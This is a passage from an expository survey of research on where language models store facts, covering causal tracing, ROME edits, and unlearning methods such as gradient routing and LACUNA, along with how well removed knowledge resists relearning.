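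In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced facts by running a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. In the first run, which is normal, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers save all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer, which will probably make the model answer wrongly. In the third, they add the noise again but restore the saved activations at one token and one layer, and the later layers continue from there. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the indirect effect of that token and layer.

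In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a similar prompt. The noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would have recovered half the loss.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the activations at a single token and layer recovered up to 8.7 of those points. The largest recovery came at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle") in the 15th layer. Restoring only the MLP outputs around there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also found strong effects at the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, because the model is about to give its answer there.

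In a further test, they restored an early layer but held the later MLP outputs for that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, which suggests that those layers contribute to the answer through the MLPs above them. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a subject's name and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

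### Writing "Paris" into one layer

To test this account, Meng and colleagues designed an edit called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats W, the second weight matrix of an MLP, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key *k* is the pattern of activations inside the MLP at the subject's last token, and the value *v* = W*k* is what the MLP adds to the running sum.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first compute its key k\*, averaged over 50 short random openings so that it doesn't depend on the preceding words. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally they change the matrix:

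Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

Here C describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. Of all the matrices that do this, the new matrix changes the other stored values least, as measured by total squared error.

The formula also shows how far an edit spills over. For another subject with key k′, the output moves by (v\* − Wk\*) times

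[k\*ᵀC⁻¹k′] / [k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*]

If C were the identity matrix and the two keys had equal length, this fraction would be their cosine similarity. A subject whose key had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the Space Needle's would then receive half the change meant for the Space Needle. Overlap between keys therefore affects the damage from a ROME edit much as overlap between directions affects the damage from subtracting one.

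ROME worked well on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled for testing edits. In nearly all of 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more probable than the true one, as it did for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer achieved 87.9% on rephrased prompts but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

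These scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so they don't measure whether someone could still recover "Seattle" from the edited model. Meng and colleagues intended ROME for studying how models store facts.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested its editing method, ROME, at different tokens and layers. Edits generalized best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. This was close to the location that causal tracing had identified, and the paper took the match as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts.

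### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

The match was between two averages, which can agree even if tracing doesn't show where to edit individual facts. Suppose tracing points to layer 3 for one fact and layer 17 for another, but both are easiest to edit at layer 10. The traced layers also average 10, but anyone who followed the tracing result would choose the wrong layer both times.

Hase and colleagues therefore made the comparison separately for each fact. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers 4 to 9 that developers usually edited. They then used ROME to edit every fact at each of nine layers. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

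At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

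Most of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from the last layer, where editing works much less well. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer, which left little for tracing to explain there. But this can't fully explain the result, because Hase and colleagues found the same thing in settings where edit success varied more. They tried four editing methods, including two kinds of fine-tuning, on five editing problems. On average, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

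One of the five problems was erasure, in which the researchers lowered the probability of "Spain" instead of making the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. Tracing added no more than about 1.5 points here, although they had expected knowing where a fact is stored to help more with erasing it than with replacing it. Tracing added the most, but still only about 3 points, on an artificial problem in which the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noisy subject that tracing uses. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, scores based on rephrased prompts and similar subjects, and a localization method that sets activations to zero.

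Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. This is plausible because each layer adds to the running sum. Suppose layers 4 to 8 each add one unit of "Seattle" for the Space Needle. An edit at layer 12 that adds ten units of "Paris" changes the answer but leaves the five units of "Seattle" in place. The edit works, but it doesn't remove the fact, because a probe or a differently worded question may still reveal the old answer.

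This explanation has an unresolved difficulty. Hase and colleagues point out that exchanging a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the sum. Meng and colleagues, however, had based their conjecture about interchangeable MLPs on an earlier finding that exchanging layers changes little. Both groups agree that ROME works at many layers, but the reason is still unclear.

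Tracing did draw attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues consider this a real insight from tracing, but note that nobody had tested it fact by fact.

### Tests on newer models

Hase and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for larger models. Tests from 2026 on models with 7 to 12 billion weights mostly support their findings about layers.

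Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which write from left to right, with LLaDA and Dream, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps. In all four models, tracing pointed to MLPs in the early to middle layers at the subject's last token. In LLaDA and Dream, editing also worked best at that token and much less well at tokens after the subject. But the best layers for editing only partly matched the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits on them.

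Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested whether each fact needs to be edited at its own layer. Using a variant of ROME, they edited facts from five datasets at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that was best on average. On CounterFact in Llama 2, the single layer succeeded 99.95% of the time and the individual layers 100%. The gap was largest on WikiBio, where the single layer reached 82.6% in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% in Gemma 3, and the individual layers reached 89.0% and 93.0%. Layers chosen by tracing reached only 68.9% and 68.2% on WikiBio in the same two models. The researchers chose the single layer using the same facts they tested it on, which inflates its results. In further tests, however, a layer chosen on one set of facts usually worked well on others.

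A smaller comparison gives tracing more support. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to Gemma 3 succeeded 95.2% of the time in traced layers and 94.8% in the last three layers. On a finer-grained test of generalization, the scores were 75.0 and 70.9. Tracing therefore did better than an arbitrary choice of layers, but the last three are a weak baseline because Meng and colleagues found that the model prepares its output there.

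Developers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, uses it to pick six adjacent layers in each model, and in Llama 3.1 8B the effect peaks at layer 4. This does no harm if those layers are good ones to edit, but a developer could find them without tracing.

### Restoring an answer and removing one

The mismatch arises partly because tracing tests whether restoring one part of a damaged run is *sufficient* to bring the answer back. To remove a fact, a developer needs to know whether that part is *necessary*, meaning that the answer disappears without it and no other part of the model produces it instead.

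Tracing can give high scores to parts of a model that are useless to delete on their own, and low scores to parts whose deletion would remove the answer. In a model where either of two MLPs can supply "Seattle" on its own, noise in the subject disables both. Restoring either one brings back the answer, so both get the highest possible score, but deleting either one changes nothing. If the model instead needs both MLPs, restoring one alone has no effect, so both score zero, but deleting either one removes the answer.

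An edit can replace a model's answer even if the edited part is neither sufficient nor necessary for the old answer, as long as that part contributes enough toward the new one.

The obvious remedy is to test necessity directly, by deleting (or "ablating") a part and watching the output. But language models can compensate for the loss at once, without any further training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this self-repair and illustrates it with a toy model. An input *u* passes through a part *x*, which copies it, and a second part *f* watches the first:

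y = x + f(x, u)

The second part adds nothing if *x* equals *u*, and adds *u* otherwise. With an input of 5, the intact model outputs 5 + 0, and after someone sets *x* to zero, it outputs 0 + 5. In the intact model *x* supplies the whole output, but because the total is still 5 without it, the experiment seems to show that *x* does nothing.

The output can also stay unchanged because the second part always subtracts *x*, which makes the output zero both before and after the deletion. *The Hydra Effect* reports that both toy circuits are surprisingly good models of what happens in real language models.

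In practice the repair is usually partial. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which studies GPT-2 Small and four instruction-tuned models, notes that because other parts compensate, deleting a part can make it look less important than it is, and that tests of unlearning rely on the same kind of inference. So far, researchers have found compensating parts only in late layers, but there may be others in earlier layers, because the usual way of measuring compensation becomes less accurate further from the output.

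A fact is harder to remove when several parts of a model can supply it, and tracing cannot reveal the parts that contribute nothing until another one fails. To be confident that the fact is gone, a developer has to disable every part that could supply it.

### A successful edit at a random place

A successful edit might show where a fact is stored even if tracing can't. Researchers often conclude that a part of a model is responsible for a behaviour when changing that part changes the behaviour as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, an open model. They worked with its 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention layers.

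An earlier method trained a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It steered the model by adding to each selected head a vector equal to the difference between that head's average activations for true and for false answers. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared the result with steering 16 sets of 16 random heads. Steering the selected heads worked far better, and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect.

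This result may be weaker evidence that truthfulness is localized in the selected heads than it looks, because the researchers used the same activations to select the heads and to construct the vectors. In a head where a probe can't separate true from false answers, the difference between their average activations is mostly noise, so the method gives that head a poor vector. The comparison may therefore have shown only that the random heads received worse edits.

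Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained a small adjustment to the chosen heads' contribution, using an objective that favours true answers over false ones. To set an upper limit, they trained the same kind of adjustment on all 1,024 heads. The 16 selected heads now did about as well as the full set, but so did many of the random sets.

Adjusting a single attention head could be enough to control the model's truthfulness. When the researchers tried 24 random heads one at a time, five worked as well as adjusting the whole model, although none of the five had an accurate probe. If that proportion held throughout the model, more than 200 heads could each control its truthfulness, so none of them could be identified as the single location of truthfulness.

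The experiment covers only one fairly old model, and truthfulness is a broad property of answers, more like a tone than a fact. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers instead of what the model writes. Wang and Veitch were also adding a behaviour rather than removing one. Each of 200 heads can make a model more truthful, but deleting any of them wouldn't necessarily make it less truthful. For a developer who wants to remove a concept, the result suggests that an edit may change the output even if its location is unrelated to how the model represents that concept.

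### Where the model looks a fact up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that location can matter. The researchers agree that tracing is a poor guide, and attribute this to what tracing measures. According to earlier research on factual recall, a model answers a question such as "What sport does this athlete play?" in two stages. In the lookup stage, MLPs add the athlete's sport to the activations at the name. In the extraction stage, later parts of the model pick out the sport and turn it into a word at the end of the prompt.

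Methods that measure effects on the output tend to favour the parts of the model that perform extraction, because those parts act on the output directly. If a developer disables them, the sport is still in the activations, and another form of question may draw it out through different parts. Disabling lookup should prevent the sport from entering the activations.

Guo and colleagues tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, with 1,567 athletes from three sports. To find the lookup stage, they trained a probe after each layer to read an athlete's sport. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. CounterFact answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn, so for those facts they first found the parts of the model that write the answer to the output, then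 the MLPs that supply them. This second method is still a form of tracing, but it measures effects on an intermediate step.

They then fine-tuned only the selected parts, keeping the number of trainable weights the same for the lookup, traced and random selections. In one task, the model had to forget that any of the basketball players play basketball. The table shows how often it still answered "basketball" for them, first with the kind of prompt used in training and then in a multiple-choice question with four sports. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

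| Parts trained | Direct prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The problem is clearest for edits located with attribution patching. After these edits, the model never gave the right answer to a direct prompt, but it still chose it in more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions.

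The advantage of lookup over no localization is much smaller, at 11.0% against 19.6%. Both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing. The training had pushed down the probability of "basketball" for every basketball player, so the model may have learned to avoid that answer without losing the fact. The clearest result in the table is that training the traced parts is worse than training everything.

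Training at the lookup stage beat all the alternatives more convincingly on a second task. Guo and colleagues taught the model a wrong sport for each of 16 or 64 athletes, so there was no single answer to avoid every time. On multiple-choice questions, models trained at the lookup stage gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than any of the others. Lookup training also did best on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact facts. It usually did best on rephrased CounterFact prompts too, but training randomly chosen parts worked better when the researchers edited the facts in four batches.

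### Relearning and probes

Guo and colleagues tested durability by retraining each edited model on the true sports of half the chosen athletes, then asking it about the other half. Since knowing one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, any answers the model recovered should come from information the edit failed to remove. Models edited at the traced parts recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup stage.

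However, the random, all-MLP and whole-model versions were nearly as resistant as the lookup version. The test therefore shows that traced parts are a bad place to edit, but it gives little reason to think that finding the lookup stage makes a removal more durable than editing without finding a location first.

The other relearning tests did not distinguish between the methods. When the edit covered every player of one sport, retraining on half the players restored the answers for the rest in every version, because the model could infer that they all played the same sport. On CounterFact, no version recovered more than 7%.

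The researchers also looked for the old answer inside the edited models. They trained probes on athletes whose sports they hadn't changed, then applied the probes to athletes whose sports they had changed. In models edited at the traced parts, the probes identified the original sport with almost 100% accuracy in some early layers. We would expect this from the running-sum example, where the edit adds a new answer and leaves the old one in place. The probes found the original sport least often in models edited at the lookup stage.

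Some of that advantage comes from how Guo and colleagues chose the lookup layers. They picked layers where probes began to succeed, so training those layers was likely to disrupt what the probes detect. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all the MLPs, or random MLPs worked about as well.

Searches over soft tokens showed a similar pattern in that model, recovering more than 60% of the answers after edits to the traced parts but less than 40% after edits to the lookup stage, all the MLPs or the whole model. In most other cases, the searches recovered little after any of these edits.

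### Vectors in the weights

Lookup layers are still large targets, with hundreds of millions of weights. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for much smaller ones. Each neuron in an MLP has an output vector in the weights, which the MLP adds to the running sum in proportion to the neuron's activation. Multiplying this vector by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives a list of the words it makes more likely. If the list is mostly words like "Hogwarts" and "wizard", the vector is probably related to Harry Potter.

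Hong and colleagues used this method to find what they call concept vectors, and built a benchmark from hundreds of them in two open language models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors and mostly stopped the model from using them while it ran, much as training the output in the 16-feature network left feature B in the compressed numbers. When the researchers ablated the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became less vulnerable to attacks designed to recover it.

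The concepts passed this test of necessity, but the benchmark includes only concepts for which the researchers had found a clear vector. It shows that some concepts depend on a small, identifiable set of weights, but not how many do. A concept without such a vector may be much harder to remove.

Knowing the right layer may not be enough, either. Guo and colleagues point out that Hong's group also tried to unlearn concepts by training the MLPs that contain the vectors, but no method removed the remaining knowledge unless it was told which vectors to target. *LACUNA* (2026) supports targeting precisely, since facts were hard to recover after simple unlearning in models where the researchers knew which weights stored them.

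### Whether concentrated facts are easier to remove

If concentration predicted the outcome, facts that tracing locates in only a few layers should be the easiest to target. Hase and colleagues repeated their analysis on just these facts, using methods that edit five layers at once and could cover every layer where tracing had found the fact. Tracing was no more informative about where to edit than before. They didn't report whether these facts were easier to edit than the rest, so the result is evidence against using tracing to choose layers, but not direct evidence against concentration.

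Park and Jo found that tracing effects were weaker and more spread out in LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in blanks, than in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, even for facts that the models predicted with similar confidence. Edits whose new answer was a single token worked in both kinds of model. Longer answers failed much more often in LLaDA and Dream. Park and Jo attributed this to computing the edit with the whole answer blank, although these models work from partly filled answers as they generate text. Including partly filled answers when computing the edit restored most of the performance. The way the models generated text therefore mattered more to the edit than how concentrated the fact was.

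The most concentrated part of the mechanism may even be the wrong place to edit. Guo and colleagues describe the lookup stage as more diffuse than the extraction stage, which many facts share. For 16 CounterFact facts, the extraction stage included attention heads with 27 million weights, while the lookup MLPs had 1.13 billion. A search for the smallest set of weights that controls the answer would tend to find those heads. Editing them is a good way to block the answer to a direct question but a poor way to remove the fact.

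A fact may also have more than one location. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in Llama 3 and two Qwen models and found that a rule's formula and description had their strongest effects in earlier layers, while examples of its use had theirs in the middle layers. A developer who traced only the formula could miss the layers that matter when the model applies the rule.

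The kind of localization that helps therefore depends on the goal. The subject's last token is a good place to edit if the goal is to change an answer, and a developer can choose the layer by trying several on a sample of facts. If the goal is to remove an answer so that rephrased questions and probes don't reveal it, the lookup stage is a better target than the parts that tracing selects. Avoiding the traced parts also helps the removal resist retraining, but Guo and colleagues' results give little reason to prefer editing the lookup stage to editing the whole model. Ablating concept vectors is more promising for this purpose because it tests whether the model can do without particular weights, but it is an option only for concepts that have such vectors.

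## Language models trained to store knowledge in known places

Tracing, probes and concept vectors are ways of inferring where a model stores a fact. Checking their answers requires knowing the true location. Grading the other methods against one method's answer measures only whether they agree, and they could all be wrong. *LACUNA* calls this approach circular.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the location in advance. They train a model so that only the chosen weights learn a particular body of knowledge, and then try to remove it. Tracing experiments couldn't test whether removal works better when a developer knows exactly which weights hold a concept, but this method can.

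### Gradient masking

In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token using all its weights. The computer then calculates a loss, which measures how bad the prediction was, and a gradient for every weight, which measures how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally, it moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient masking changes only this last step:

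new weight = old weight − η · m · gradient

Here η sets the step size, and m is 1 if the current example may change this weight and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model's output is the sum of two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at zero, and the correct output is 1. The loss is (*a* + *b* − 1)², so both gradients start at −2. With a learning rate η of 0.25 and no mask, both weights rise to 0.5 and the output is correct, but deleting *a* would leave half the answer in *b*. If a mask blocks the gradient to *b*, then *a* rises to 0.5, then 0.75, and continues toward 1 while *b* stays at zero, so deleting *a* removes the whole answer.

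Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues generalized this technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Their version can multiply the gradient passing through any connection in a network, using different multipliers for each training example. In most of their experiments, the multipliers were 0 or 1 and applied to the activations of a few layers. An activation with a multiplier of 0 still passed forward as usual, but it was treated as a constant when gradients were calculated, so the weights that produced it didn't learn from that example.

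In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million weights on web text. Whenever the next word was "California", 13 of the 20 layers could learn only through the first entry in their lists of activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry were "California" and its variants, followed by Oregon, Colorado and Texas, even though the researchers hadn't restricted learning for those other states.

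This effect is called absorption. Once the chosen weights carry a useful feature, the model makes smaller errors on related text, so other weights are under less pressure to learn it. Absorption could help a developer who fails to label some of the unwanted material.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to predict stories that mention trees or forests, which made up a fifth of the data. They added neurons to the model and steered learning from stories labelled as mentioning trees or forests toward those neurons. After training, they deleted the neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When some of the tree and forest stories were unlabelled, this method removed more of the ability than data filtering (training from scratch without the labelled stories).

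When every tree story had a label, filtering resisted retraining best, and the routed model did no better than RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) after the researchers adjusted for the routed model's worse overall predictions. RMU fine-tunes a trained model to scramble its activations on the unwanted subject.

Deletion was less clean in a model with 700 million weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on a set of texts related to bioweapons (by 1.69). They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and tried to restore the virology with 20 steps on two of the bioweapons texts. The remaining increase was 0.18 on the bioweapons texts but only 0.03 on web text.

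### Confining biology and deleting it

Masking an activation also blocks gradients from reaching earlier layers, and the matrix that takes the activation as input can still be updated. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated all the gradients normally and then set those of the protected weights to zero.

In the main experiment, researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. In each of its 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training on biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text, updated only these reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the rest updated the whole model normally. After training, the researchers set the reserved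 weights to zero permanently.

They compared the result with two filtered models. One was trained without the biology articles, and the other without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry, or earth and the environment. The table converts each model's loss into a compute penalty, where 5% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5% less computation. The last column shows how many steps of further training, on a mixture of biology and other articles, brought the biology loss back to an ordinary model's level.

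| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general subjects | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering biology | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Masking, then deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The negative penalties arise because the filtered models were trained on other articles with the computation that filtering freed. When RMU was applied to an ordinary model after training, its effect lasted only 50 steps. Shilov and colleagues also compared the masked model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general loss. The masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the filtered model trained without biology articles, so its resistance didn't come simply from being a slightly worse model.

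This is weaker evidence than it looks that a concentrated concept is easier to remove durably, because the masking had worked partly as a data filter and the model had never learned much biology. Even before the deletion, its penalty on biology was 85%, so it predicted biology articles about as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation.

A looser version gave biology more neurons and let biology articles also change the word embeddings and the MLPs' output matrices. This cut the penalty on biology to 30% before deletion, and deletion raised it to 88%. This result is better evidence that a model can learn a subject and still keep most of it in removable weights, but the relearning test used the strict version.

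Shilov and colleagues also measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the weights that remain. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

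### Unlearning at the true location and at a random one

A finished model usually has no region reserved for a concept that a developer could delete, because the weights that hold the concept are also used for other things. The developer can still restrict unlearning to those weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether this helps in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors.

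They first fine-tuned all the weights on 90% of the questions, which the model was supposed to keep. Next they chose a random 10% of the MLPs' output vectors, the same kind of unit in which Hong and colleagues found concept vectors, and trained only those on the remaining questions. Finally they made the model unlearn the remaining questions by changing either the same vectors or a random set of the same size elsewhere.

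Lee and colleagues repeated this with four unlearning objectives, including RMU and NPO (negative preference optimization), which treats the unwanted answers as examples of what not to write. Because a method can score well on forgetting just by damaging the whole model, they blended each unlearned model with the original in 21 different proportions and measured retention at each level of forgetting. They then calculated the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off between forgetting and retention.

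For Llama and NPO, the area was 0.619 at the true location and 0.625 at the random one. Across both models and all four objectives, the average gap between paired runs was at most 0.018, and no difference came close to statistical significance. A smaller test with invented phone numbers and email addresses gave the same result.

The objectives might have been the problem, since they reward a change in the model's answers without specifying what the planted vectors should become. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct objective, training each MLP to reproduce the outputs of the model from the first step, which had never seen the unwanted questions. The random vectors could do this about as well as the planted ones.

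This is possible because an MLP adds its vectors together. If the planted vectors contribute five units toward an author's birthplace, training can make other vectors in the same layer contribute minus five, and the total is the same as if the model had never learned the fact. Lee and colleagues conclude that unlearning doesn't depend on changing one particular set of weights.

Their evidence on the trade-off between forgetting and retention is convincing, at least for knowledge planted in MLPs. But they didn't test whether the removals survive further training, where the knowledge's location could matter more. If unlearning only cancels the planted vectors, they are still in the model, and any training that disturbs the cancellation could expose them.

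### Personal details in scattered weights

*LACUNA* adds a test of further training. It planted the details of 1,200 invented people in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. It divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the individual weights, with no overlap, excluding the embeddings, normalization layers and last two layers. Training on a person's details could change only the weights assigned to their group, while training on ordinary text could change any weight. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models didn't memorize enough. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three formed the retain set.

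The researchers scored how precisely each unlearning method targeted the planted weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight shows more of the expected change than a randomly chosen weight elsewhere, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. They tested AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME that edits early and middle layers; MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose parts of the model; and SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO that can change any weight.

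The fourth method, OracleGrad, was given the true weights and could change only those, so its high localization score is almost automatic. It raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and it shows what a perfectly targeted method could achieve. The table gives results for the 1B model. The localization scores come from the email experiment, and the other columns show the percentage of tokens in the unwanted answers that the model still got right.

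| Method | Localization score | Email address | Phone number | Driver's license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 6.3% | 0.1% |

To test the effect of further training, the researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model on details it had memorized about other invented people, who were in neither set. They then prompted it 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had their details leaked at least once. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses. SimNPO leaked fewer and OracleGrad leaked the fewest, but the two were equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licenses.

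*LACUNA* treats the email result as a sign that precise unlearning erases information instead of hiding it. The numerical fields make this less convincing, because SimNPO targeted the planted weights just as poorly there and still did as well as OracleGrad. The results may also depend on how thoroughly each method had suppressed the answers before the further training. SimNPO left many more email tokens than OracleGrad did, but few tokens of phone numbers or licenses. Suppression can't be the whole explanation, though, because MemFlex also left almost nothing of the phone numbers and licenses but was unusually resistant to leakage only for phone numbers in the 7B model, where it leaked none.

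The further training was also mild. It changed only the last two layers, following the procedure the researchers had used to teach the models to answer questions. Those layers contain no planted weights, so the test shows whether they can learn to use what the earlier layers still contain. Shilov and colleagues set a harder test by retraining every weight on the deleted subject.

### Why the results seem to conflict

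Lee and colleagues found that access to the true location of the knowledge gave no advantage, while *LACUNA* found that a method with such access did best overall. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Lee and colleagues | *LACUNA* |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the forget set | 10% of MLP output vectors | 15% of the eligible individual weights |
| Location of the retain set | Any weight, including the planted vectors | A separate 15% of the weights |
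| Comparison | True location against an equally large random one | A method told the location against three others |
| Objective | The same at both locations | Different for each method |
| Further training | Not tested | Last two layers, on other people's details |

The comparison by Lee and colleagues isolates the effect of location because nothing else changes between the two conditions. In *LACUNA*, OracleGrad is given the location of the details, but it also differs from SimNPO in its objective and in how many weights it can change. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5. OracleGrad may have done less damage because it was given the right weights, but changing any 15% of the weights might have had the same effect.

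Where the retained knowledge is stored may also matter. In *LACUNA*, the retain set has its own reserved weights, so a method that changes only the forget set's weights leaves them intact. Lee and colleagues let training on the retained questions change every weight, so some of that knowledge was probably stored in the planted vectors too, and even unlearning at the true location could damage it.

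The results are compatible because location may make little difference to what a model forgets and retains immediately after unlearning but still affect whether the forgotten material comes back. Researchers could test this by running OracleGrad's objective on a random 15% of the weights in *LACUNA*'s models, then training both this version and the original OracleGrad version further. Neither group ran this experiment.

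### Reducing overlap during training

Researchers can also use gradient masking to vary how much a concept overlaps with others, which they can't control in ordinary models. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six versions of the Wikipedia model that Shilov and colleagues had used. They trained the first without masking and the others with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, they didn't delete the biology weights.

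More masking moved the final-layer activations for biology articles further from those for other articles, by three measures. The researchers then applied three ordinary unlearning methods, none of which used any information about the masks. They compared the damage to other subjects once each method had raised the loss on biology by the same amount.

RMU and a form of gradient ascent (which raises the loss on the forget set) did about a quarter as much damage to the models with the least overlap as to the unmasked model. With the third method, which pushes all the weights away from their old values, the damage was lower by a factor of about 1.3, but the error ranges were wide enough that this difference could be noise.

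This is more direct evidence that overlap predicts damage than the earlier work on gender and professions, because the researchers measured overlap separately from damage and compared models using the same data and unlearning methods. But masking also concentrates biology in a few heads and neurons, so the damage could have fallen because biology shared less with other subjects, because it occupied fewer weights, or both. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed properties of the models besides overlap. They also didn't test durability, so their results don't show whether less overlap makes a removal last longer.

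### Ordinary training and released models

All these experiments show what happens if a model stores a concept in particular weights, but not whether ordinary training stores concepts that way. *LACUNA* acknowledges that memories may not be very localized in ordinary models, and its models memorized fewer details with masks than without them. Ordinary training is also unlikely to store a concept in a random scatter of weights. The concept vectors that Hong and colleagues found are better evidence that ordinary training localizes some concepts.

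Developers could instead choose where a model stores sensitive knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds small removable modules to every MLP layer, one for each sensitive subject. A developer can switch each module on or off, so a model with four modules has 16 configurations.

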